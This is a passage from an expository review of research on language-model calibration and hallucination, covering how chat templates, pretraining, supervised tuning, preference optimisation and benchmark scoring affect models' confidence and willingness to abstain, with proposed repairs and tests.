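The chat template also affects how confident a model is in a given answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed instruct models a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. One version of the prompt put the answer in the user's turn, and the other put the same answer in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it.

Models were more confident when the answer appeared as their own. Their confidence rose by an average of 18 points when they stated a percentage and 27 points when they chose from a scale from "very low" to "very high". It rose by 16 points under a third method, P(True), in which researchers ask whether the answer is correct and use the model's probability for the word "true" as its confidence. GPT-5.2's confidence rose by 8 to 22 points.

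Only one of the four options in a question can be right, so a model's confidence levels for the four should add up to 100%. The average total was between about 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's.

For these multiple-choice questions, the researchers inserted every option in turn, so the model hadn't chosen most of the answers that appeared as its own. Placing them in the assistant's turn was apparently enough to produce the effect. The wording may also have contributed, because the test that asked for a percentage referred to "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other. Further tests on maths, common misconceptions and open-ended questions gave the same overall result, with smaller average differences in most cases.

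Given this finding, a simple fix is to copy the model's answer into a new user message before asking about it. This lowered expected calibration error (ECE) on MMLU by an average of 10 to 26 points, depending on the method. The totals above 100% show that it doesn't eliminate the overconfidence.

### Why predicting text can produce calibration

Base models are calibrated even though developers don't train them to judge their own answers. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that this calibration follows from the loss used in pretraining.

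Suppose that whenever a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 70%, that answer is right only 60% of the time, and there is one alternative. The average loss is

$$-0.6 \ln 0.7 - 0.4 \ln 0.3 \approx 0.696.$$

If the model lowered its 70% to 60% in all these cases, the loss would be

$$-0.6 \ln 0.6 - 0.4 \ln 0.4 \approx 0.673.$$

Training should find this improvement if the model can easily learn it. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They don't prove that pretraining finds every easy adjustment, but they consider it a plausible assumption.

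An adjustment is easy only if the model can estimate its confidence before it starts writing. It can't lower the probability of every way of saying "Lima" unless it can predict that it will probably say Lima. If this is right, base models should be calibrated when they answer directly, but not when they work through a long calculation whose result they can't predict.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether models' confidence matched their accuracy in over 650 experiments on trivia and maths, with models from four families. They measured confidence by how much 50 sampled answers to each question agreed. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, even the small ones. When base models reasoned step by step about maths, they became underconfident, because the right answer was usually the most common one but only by a modest margin. Instruct models were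 often miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

#### Only for familiar text

The argument applies only to the kind of text on which training lowered the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues note that both the questions and the form of the prompt must be reasonably similar to the pretraining text. For instance, they would expect different results on TruthfulQA, which consists of questions about common misconceptions.

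The theory therefore doesn't guarantee that a base model is calibrated on a prompt style absent from pretraining. Suppose a base model answers *Peru ∴ capital ⇒ ▢* with "Cusco" at 70% confidence, and makes similar mistakes about other countries. If pretraining had included many such prompts with their answers, each mistake would have raised the loss, and training would have lowered the 70%. Without them, training would not have corrected the overconfidence directly. A base model might still be well calibrated on such a style if what it learned from other formats carried over.

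The experiments don't test this case. Every prompt included five solved examples in the required style, so even a model that had rarely seen the style before could have learned it from the prompt.

### Supervised tuning and the later stages

The theory also suggests that preference optimisation and reinforcement learning should do more harm than instruction tuning. Instruction tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, so it still rewards probabilities that match how often answers are right, at least on text like the tuning data. The other two methods use different objectives, which need not reward this.

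Reinforcement learning for correct answers can make a model more certain than its accuracy justifies. Suppose a model's preferred answer is right 60% of the time and its alternative is right the other 40%. If it gives the two answers in those proportions, it will be right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. Always giving the preferred answer raises this to 60% and earns more reward. Training for reward therefore pushes agreement among samples towards 100%, although accuracy can't go above 60%.

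Nakkiran and colleagues compared Mistral-7B with two Zephyr models tuned from it. The one with only supervised tuning was better calibrated than the one that had also undergone preference optimisation, which was badly miscalibrated. An earlier study by He and colleagues found a similar pattern on multiple-choice questions, with confidence staying level during supervised tuning and rising sharply during preference optimisation. But they also tested Zephyr models, so the two studies aren't independent evidence. In a second model family, built on Llama, they found that confidence rose during supervised tuning too.

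*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Olmo2 after each stage of tuning, using trivia questions with free-form answers. The model was worse calibrated than the base model after every stage, including supervised tuning. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that preference optimisation and reinforcement learning multiplied the number of confident errors by up to 13.7 in Mistral and Llama models. This count somewhat exaggerates the change in calibration, because a model that becomes more confident in all its answers will make more confident errors even if many of its confident answers are right.

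Supervised tuning thus seems to harm calibration less than the later stages do, though it still does some harm. The theory explains why it can preserve calibration on familiar material. It doesn't cover the default responses a model may learn from tuning examples about unfamiliar facts, or rewards that favour guessing over admitting ignorance.

### Confidence under different prompt styles

Few studies measure calibration while changing the form of the prompt. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) does so for small open models, mainly five instruct models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. It presents each question in five ways, including a paraphrase, a version with solved examples and a version with the instruction before the input.

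On MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question, the five models were right only 16% to 29% of the time. Their stated confidence was 60 to 78 points higher than that. Their answer probabilities were much better calibrated, as these three models show:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE of answer probability | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.7 | 8.5 | 62.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.5 | 12.5 | 70.7 |
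| Gemma-3-4B | 15.7 | 49.7 | 78.3 |

On easier tests, neither measure was consistently better. This fits Llama's results on ARC-Easy and MMLU, where high stated confidence was most harmful on hard questions.

Moving the instruction sometimes greatly changed accuracy. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy fell from 74.7% to 27.6% when the instruction was no longer next to the news story to be classified. Karmakar and Chatterjee's main analysis of stated confidence can't show whether confidence fell too, because it concerns MMLU-Pro, where moving the instruction made little difference, and it averages over the prompt versions.

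Prompt wording can even make confidence impossible to measure. After one paraphrased prompt for film reviews, only 0.2% of Mistral-7B's replies to the confidence question contained a number the software could read. Changing how the answer probabilities were scaled during scoring shifted ECE by 14.9 points on average, more than the 13.1 points that post-training added in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' comparison. ECE figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

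No prompt style reliably solves the problem. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) compared five styles on questions about whether one variable directly causes another, and none gave the best calibration throughout. Asking for step-by-step reasoning brought one Gemma model's stated confidence closer to its accuracy on three datasets, but didn't consistently help it separate right answers from wrong ones.

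Small rewordings often leave confidence almost unchanged. *Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for their confidence in two slightly different ways, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. Xia and colleagues tested ten methods of estimating confidence on 11 models. Most methods gave steady scores when a reworded prompt produced the same answer, but they were poor at giving different scores to answers with different meanings.

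Confidence should stay steady across prompt styles only if accuracy does too. If a model is accurate on prompts in plain English but inaccurate on prompts in an invented notation, its confidence should fall when the notation replaces the English. Xia and colleagues' measure of steady confidence includes only prompts that led to equivalent answers, so it leaves out cases where a new style changes the answer.

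None of these studies shows that a prompt style was absent from pretraining. Their paraphrases, reordered instructions and requests for reasoning all use ordinary English. The comparison of instruct models with and without a chat template is closer to a test of an absent style, because the templates' markers may have been absent from pretraining, but those models had learned their templates during tuning. A direct test would ask a model the same questions in English and in a new notation, and measure whether its confidence falls as much as its accuracy.

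### Repairs

#### Using the base model as a reference

If post-training damages calibration, the base model may still hold a better estimate. Tan and colleagues let the instruct model answer, then had the base model read the question and answer. Their measure of confidence is the average probability that the base model gives to the answer's tokens:

$$c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

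For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this method reduced ECE on trivia questions from 17.3 points to 3.1. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, ECE fell from 45.3 to 24.6. Across three models and five datasets, ECE was 42.9% lower on average than with the best rival methods that need no answer key. Methods that use an answer key can do better on some tests. Temperature scaling, which adjusts all the probabilities with a single number fitted to marked answers, reached 4.6 on Natural Questions.

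This repair would be risky for a prompt style absent from pretraining because it relies on the base model being well calibrated on the prompt. The theory can't guarantee that calibration for such styles.

Other evidence suggests that post-training doesn't erase the base model's information. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) identified a direction in base models' internal states that corresponds to confidence. Adding or subtracting this direction also changed the stated confidence of the instruct versions in all three model families tested. The instruct models may therefore still carry a usable signal that their stated confidence doesn't reflect.

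#### Sampling over several wordings

A model can answer one wording of a question the same way every time but answer another wording differently. Suppose three phrasings always produce "Lima" and three others always produce "Cusco". Repeated samples from any single phrasing would suggest 100% confidence, but one sample from each of the six would suggest 50%.

In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared six samples from one wording with one sample from each of six paraphrases, on two sets of factual questions. Using paraphrases made uncertainty a better predictor of wrong answers without lowering accuracy. They call this better calibration, but they measured it by AUROC, which doesn't show whether confidence matched accuracy. The method could help with unfamiliar styles if a program can translate the request into several familiar ones, but then the model no longer handles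 the unfamiliar style itself.

#### Training for calibration

Developers can also reward calibration directly. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, trained models so that right answers agree with each other and wrong answers don't. For each reply, they added this term to the usual reward for being correct:

$$r = Q\,a + (1 - Q)(1 - a)$$

Here, $Q$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $a$ is the share of the other replies that give the same answer. Suppose the right answer is Lima, and a model gives eight replies, of which five say Lima, two say Cusco and one says Arequipa. Each "Lima" agrees with four of the other seven replies, so its extra reward is 4/7, or about 0.57. Each "Cusco" disagrees with six of the other seven and gets 6/7, or about 0.86, while "Arequipa" disagrees with all seven and gets 1. Because the wrong answers get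 more from this term, the ordinary reward for correctness, which adds 1 to each "Lima" and nothing to the others, is essential.

The researchers trained the models on one set of questions and tested them on that set and three others. Average ECE fell from 25.9 points to 11.1 for Qwen, from 17.3 to 10.8 for Llama and from 20.1 to 13.0 for Mistral. The three other sets had new questions but weren't meant to test new prompt styles.

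Reinforcement learning that rewards accurate *stated* confidence can only strengthen or weaken confidence values that the model produces, so it has few values to reinforce if the model nearly always states 90%. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore first uses supervised tuning to change the range of values the model states.

#### Calibration training that survived rewording

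Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, tested their training on reworded prompts, but they use "calibration" in a different sense, to mean that a model produces random outputs in requested proportions. For example, a calibrated model asked for a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean 4 should answer "4" about 20% of the time and "0" about 2% of the time.

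Researchers tuned 12 models on 24 kinds of distribution and tested them on 12 others. The typical error fell by a factor of two to four. The improvement held under four rewordings of the request, where the tuned models' worst results were better than the original model's best. Some models became worse at other tasks, especially arithmetic.

Tuning can therefore correct a model's probabilities without relying on one particular wording. Matching confidence to correctness is harder, because the request for a random number specifies the distribution the model should follow, but a question about Peru's capital contains no information about how likely the model is to get it wrong.

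## Why does a tuned model answer an unfamiliar prompt instead of showing doubt?

A tuned model often answers a question it can't handle because it was trained to. Tuning examples usually give an answer, most tests give no credit for "I don't know", and the later stages of post-training tend to reward responses that sound sure. Training can also teach a model to challenge the question. In one test from 2026, the best model clearly challenged 91% of nonsensical questions, while the worst challenged 2%. But this evidence comes from unfamiliar queries in ordinary English, so applying it to prompt styles absent from pretraining is an inference.

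### A blind guess learned in tuning

Tuning data usually contains some questions that the base model can't answer. Suppose one asks for the birthday of a little-known Peruvian painter, and the sample response gives the right date. Nothing the model learned in pretraining connects the name with the date, so the example mainly teaches it to answer such questions with a date. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) propose that many invented answers come from training on such examples. In their account, a tuned model answers an unfamiliar query with the kind of response its unfamiliar tuning examples had.

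They call this fallback an intelligent "blind guess" and define it as

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in D_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here, $D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of tuning examples that are unfamiliar to the base model, $s_i$ is the sample response or reward for example *i*, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. $P$ is a single set of response probabilities used for all these examples, whatever their prompts. The blind guess is the $P$ with the lowest total loss. In supervised tuning, this guess matches how often each response occurs among the unfamiliar examples. If half of them have the answer B and half have C, giving each letter 50% produces a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, per example. Dividing the probability evenly among A, B, C and D would produce a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39.

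Kang and colleagues tested this with Llama-2-7B on MMLU's four-option questions. They rated a question as more unfamiliar when the base model, shown a few solved examples, gave the right letter a lower probability. They tuned one copy of the model on data with right answers spread evenly over the four letters. They tuned another on data with the same even spread for familiar questions, but with right answers to unfamiliar questions split evenly between B and C.

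On familiar test questions, both copies favoured the right letter. As the questions became less familiar, the copy with evenly spread answers moved towards 25% for each letter, while the other moved towards 50% each for B and C, even when the right answer was A or D.

The researchers also tuned three copies on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short written answers:

| Sample responses in tuning | Behaviour as test questions became less familiar |
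|---|---|
| The true answer to every question | More and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, the true answer for the rest | "I don't know" more and more often |
| The same number of "I don't know" responses, assigned at random | "I don't know" about equally often throughout |

Training examples of saying "I don't know" therefore worked only when they matched the gaps in the model's own knowledge, which makes it hard to write one dataset that teaches several models to admit ignorance.

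The study's measure of unfamiliarity has a weakness because it depends on whether the base model gets a question wrong. A question about a common misconception could count as very unfamiliar even if the topic appeared thousands of times in the base model's training data and the model gave the wrong answer with high confidence.

Blind guessing is a better explanation for why a model answers than for why it is sure. A model with no idea which of four lettered options is correct should give each a probability of 25%, and that even split expresses its doubt. Such doubt is easy to miss in written answers. A model may spread its probability over hundreds of possible birthdays, but it writes only one, in the same matter-of-fact style it would use for Einstein's. Asking again would reveal the doubt, because the date would change.

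### When guessing pays

In reinforcement learning, the blind guess depends on the rewards. Kang and colleagues gave a model +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, and let it abstain. In one version abstaining earned −3, and in another it earned 0. With four options, a random guess earns on average

$$\tfrac{1}{4}(2) + \tfrac{3}{4}(-3) = -1.75.$$

Guessing is therefore better than abstaining when abstaining loses 3 points, but worse when abstaining loses nothing. On unfamiliar questions, the model trained with the 3-point penalty for abstaining increasingly guessed at random, while the model trained with no such penalty increasingly abstained.

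If a right answer scores 2 and a wrong one scores −3, an answer with probability $p$ of being right scores $5p - 3$ on average. If abstaining scores 0, answering is better only when $p$ is above 60%. If abstaining also scores −3, answering is better whenever it has any chance of being right.

Most tests of language models encourage guessing, according to Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine mark responses only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, can give some credit for "I don't know". Developers compete on these scores, so they have a reason to prefer models that guess.

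Right-or-wrong marking also gives no credit for asking the user to clarify the question. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of reading *Peru ∴ capital ⇒ ▢* correctly. It would score 0.3 on average by answering and 0 by asking what the symbols mean, even though a user might well prefer to be asked.

In one example from the study, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

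To remove the incentive, Kalai and colleagues suggest that each question should state a confidence threshold $t$ and that a wrong answer should cost $t/(1-t)$ points. Answering then beats "I don't know" when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0,$$

which is true exactly when $p > t$. A threshold of 90% means a penalty of 9 points. The rewards of +2, −3 and 0 in the reinforcement learning experiment follow the same rule with a threshold of 60%, since a mistake costs 1.5 times what a right answer earns.

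This argument shows that guessing is the best policy under such marking, but not how much of the guessing in released models is caused by the marking. A benchmark affects a model only through the developer's choices, unless training uses the same kind of score as its reward. The experiment with two rewards for abstaining is more direct evidence, because only the reward changed and the model's behaviour changed with it.

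### Rewards for sounding sure

Preference optimisation can reward confident wording. The survey *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Developers use such choices to train reward models, which score responses automatically and learn the same preference.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models rate responses higher when they state more confidence. They took pairs of responses, one better and one worse, and added to each a stated confidence out of 10, chosen at random from either 0 to 3 or 7 to 10. When two copies of the same response differed only in this number, the reward models consistently rated the copy with the higher number better, even if the response was the worse one in its original pair. When the better response had the low number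 and the worse response had the high one, the reward models rated the worse response higher much more often than they did without the numbers.

This test is somewhat artificial, because ordinary responses seldom end with a confidence score. Leng and colleagues also compared two models' answers to a set of common-sense questions before and after preference training. The models' stated confidence varied widely before the training and was nearly always high afterwards.

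The best evidence that the reward model contributes to this is that correcting it improved calibration. The researchers retrained it to reward high confidence scores on better responses and low scores on worse ones. A Llama model trained with the corrected reward model had an expected calibration error (ECE) 6.4 points lower on school maths than one trained with the ordinary reward model, and its accuracy was 2.7 points higher. It was also better calibrated than a control trained with the same requests for confidence but the ordinary reward model, so the requests alone can't explain the improvement.

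Reward models can also make blind guesses of their own. Kang and colleagues trained one on responses from GPT-3.5, which contained facts the reward model's own base model might not have known. It greatly overrated responses about unfamiliar subjects. They trained another on responses written by its own base model, which were mostly wrong when the subject was unfamiliar. This reward model, which they call "conservative", didn't overrate unfamiliar responses. They then used both in reinforcement learning and measured the share of true facts in what the trained models wrote:

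| Training | Biographies (%) | Plot summaries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning only | 47 | 45 |
| Plus reinforcement learning, ordinary reward model | 53 | 54 |
| Plus reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64 | 80 |

Training with the conservative reward model made responses about obscure subjects less detailed. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early television puppet show, the model with only supervised tuning described a small yellow dog and its owner, Jimmy. The model trained with the conservative reward model wrote only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets.

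#### Losing the minority answer

A separate problem affects the probabilities themselves. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute overconfidence after preference optimisation to "preference collapse". If $y_w$ is the response that raters preferred and $y_l$ is the other one, training typically leads to

$$\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x) + \pi(y_l \mid x)} > \Pr(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)$$

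When a tuned model compares two responses, it can give the preferred one a larger share of their combined probability than the share of people who prefer it. For example, it might give 95% to a response that 70% of people prefer. Xiao and colleagues argue that this pattern carries over to questions that raters never judged, so the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not that option is right.

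Preference collapse could turn a base model's uncertainty about an unfamiliar prompt into near certainty. If the base model gave "Cusco" a probability of 60% and "Lima" 40%, collapse might shift these to 95% and 5%. The tuned model would be no better at interpreting the prompt, but its probabilities would no longer reflect the base model's uncertainty.

As a remedy, the researchers tuned four preference-trained models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with their answers. ECE fell from 14–20 points to 2–7. It also fell on a science test that wasn't in the tuning data, from 9–13 points to 2–7. They measured each letter's probability as a share of the total for all four letters, so doubt about the answer format can't account for these figures. But the remedy's success doesn't prove that collapse was the cause, because practice on multiple-choice questions might also correct overconfidence from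 another source.

### Which stages of training make models abstain less?

Some stages of tuning make models more willing to abstain, so tuning doesn't only teach them to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on over 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, drawn from 20 datasets. Some rest on a false premise, some have no known answer, and some leave out a necessary detail, such as the dog's weight in a question about its dose of medicine. A judge model, which agreed with human labels 88% of the time, decided whether each response expressed uncertainty or otherwise avoided a direct answer.

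Kirichenko and colleagues followed one model family, Tülu 3, through its training. After supervised tuning and preference optimisation, the model abstained more often than the base model on most kinds of question. The main exception was questions with missing details, where abstention dropped sharply during supervised tuning. They suggest that the tuning data contained few questions of this kind, which would fit the blind-guess account. Reinforcement learning for correct answers then lowered abstention, as would be expected when the reward depends only on whether an answer is right.

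The increase during preference optimisation is compatible with the finding that reward models score confident answers higher, because a model can decline more questions and still be too sure of the answers it does give.

Two models tuned to reason at length did worse, abstaining 24% less on average than the instruct models they came from, including on maths and science questions. When given only the final question of a maths problem, without its background, these models often invented the missing numbers.

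The models' written reasoning often expressed uncertainty that their final answers left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models' internal states reflect whether a problem can be solved, even when the models fail to say that it can't. In these cases, the model has some information about its own difficulty but hasn't learned to act on it. This would also explain why models abstained more, without many more needless refusals, when the system prompt simply described the situations that call for abstention.

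Larger models haven't reliably been better at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues found almost no difference between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models with questions about concepts that don't exist. All six models in its main test struggled to abstain, and larger models and reasoning models often did no better than small general ones.

Models of similar size can differ greatly in how often they invent answers. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a language model that runs on users' own devices with 110 questions that had false premises. The model confidently invented an answer to 69.1% of them, 42 to 62 percentage points more than comparable small models from three other families. It refused only 0.7% of 150 ordinary questions, so its problem was too little caution rather than misplaced caution. Since all these models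 are tuned, tuning as such can't be the whole cause.

### Tests with nonsensical questions

BullshitBench, by Peter Gostev, tests whether models challenge questions that make no sense. Its second version has 100 questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics. They use real technical terms in sentences that look legitimate, and some refer to plausible methods that don't exist. Three judge models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) decide whether each response clearly rejects the premise, raises some doubts but still engages with it, or accepts it. Arena, a site that compares AI models, published results for 88 combinations of model and settings in 2026. These are some of the best results for particular models:

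| Model | Clearly rejected the premise (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78 |
| Grok 4.20, several agents | 67 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13 |
| Mistral Large | 2 |

Newer models didn't always do better. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 37%, below its predecessor. The chat version of GPT-5.5, added to the benchmark's own page, petergpt's *BullshitBench v2*, in May 2026, clearly rejected 34 of the questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27. Anthropic's scores, however, rose from 43% with Claude Opus 4.1 to 91% with Sonnet 4.6. Arena concludes that developers can train models to detect nonsense, and that size and reasoning don't produce the skill by themselves. The scores support this, though larger models tended to do better, and outsiders can't see which part of Anthropic's training caused the improvement.

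Arena also found that extra reasoning made most model families outside Anthropic worse at the test. It suggests that training for reasoning teaches models to solve whatever problem they are given. A critique, Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, attributes part of the effect to the scoring, because judges have to consider whether the answer outweighs the objection, which counts against long responses. Reasoning made Claude's responses 47 characters shorter on average and other models' responses 155 characters longer, but the correlation between the change in length and the change in score was only −0.38. A model that accepts a nonsensical premise also has more to write about, so length could be a result of the failure as well as a cause of low scores.

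A more basic limitation is that all 100 questions are nonsense, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. That model would also object to sensible requests written in an unfamiliar style, such as an odd notation.

### Would an unfamiliar style have the same effect?

These tests put faulty or unanswerable content into familiar English. *Peru ∴ capital ⇒ ▢* is the reverse, an easy question in an unfamiliar form. Kang and colleagues limited their account to queries that resemble the tuning examples in style. They remark that models tend to produce nonsense when a prompt is unlike the tuning data, but they didn't test this.

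The theory in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* doesn't answer this question either. Kalai and colleagues prove that base models will make certain kinds of errors, assuming that test prompts come from the same distribution as training prompts. They expect higher error rates on prompts that differ greatly from the training text, but they don't analyse how confident a model would be in its answers to them.

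An earlier result about simpler networks gives some reason to expect doubt. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied mostly image classifiers, including some trained on photographs of objects and tested on sketches of them. As the inputs became less like the training data, predictions moved towards the single prediction that would have the lowest average loss if given for every input. For a classifier, that prediction gives each label a probability equal to its frequency in training, so the classifier's confidence falls.

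The researchers traced this to the networks' internal signals. Each layer responds most strongly to patterns common in training, so unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals that shrank further with each layer. The output then depended mainly on the network's built-in constants, which were close to the best single prediction to give for every input. The pattern appeared across eight datasets, but not for some inputs, such as images deliberately altered to fool the network.

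A sketch of a dog shows a familiar subject in a new style, so in one way this experiment is closer to an invented notation than the trivia questions are. But these networks chose from a fixed list of labels or predicted a number. Kang and colleagues point out that a pretrained language model's fallback depends instead on the unfamiliar examples in its tuning data. If those examples all contain definite answers, the fallback may be a definite answer too.

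Researchers could test this by extending the TriviaQA experiment. They would tune the same three copies in plain English, then choose easy questions that all three answer correctly and rewrite them in an invented notation, without providing a key. Suppose the copy trained to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions did so far more often than the copy trained with randomly assigned "I don't know" responses. That would suggest that an unreadable style triggers the same fallback as an unknown fact. If both copies gave fluent wrong answers instead, that would suggest that they misread the notation without detecting a problem. Repeating the test with strings of stray symbols could check the remark about nonsense.

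The researchers could train another copy of the model on requests in several invented notations, each paired with a response that asks what the symbols mean. They would test it on a new notation, with and without a key. A model that had learned to recognise its own difficulty would ask for an explanation without the key and answer "Lima" with it. If it still asked after reading the key, it would only have learned to ask about strange symbols.
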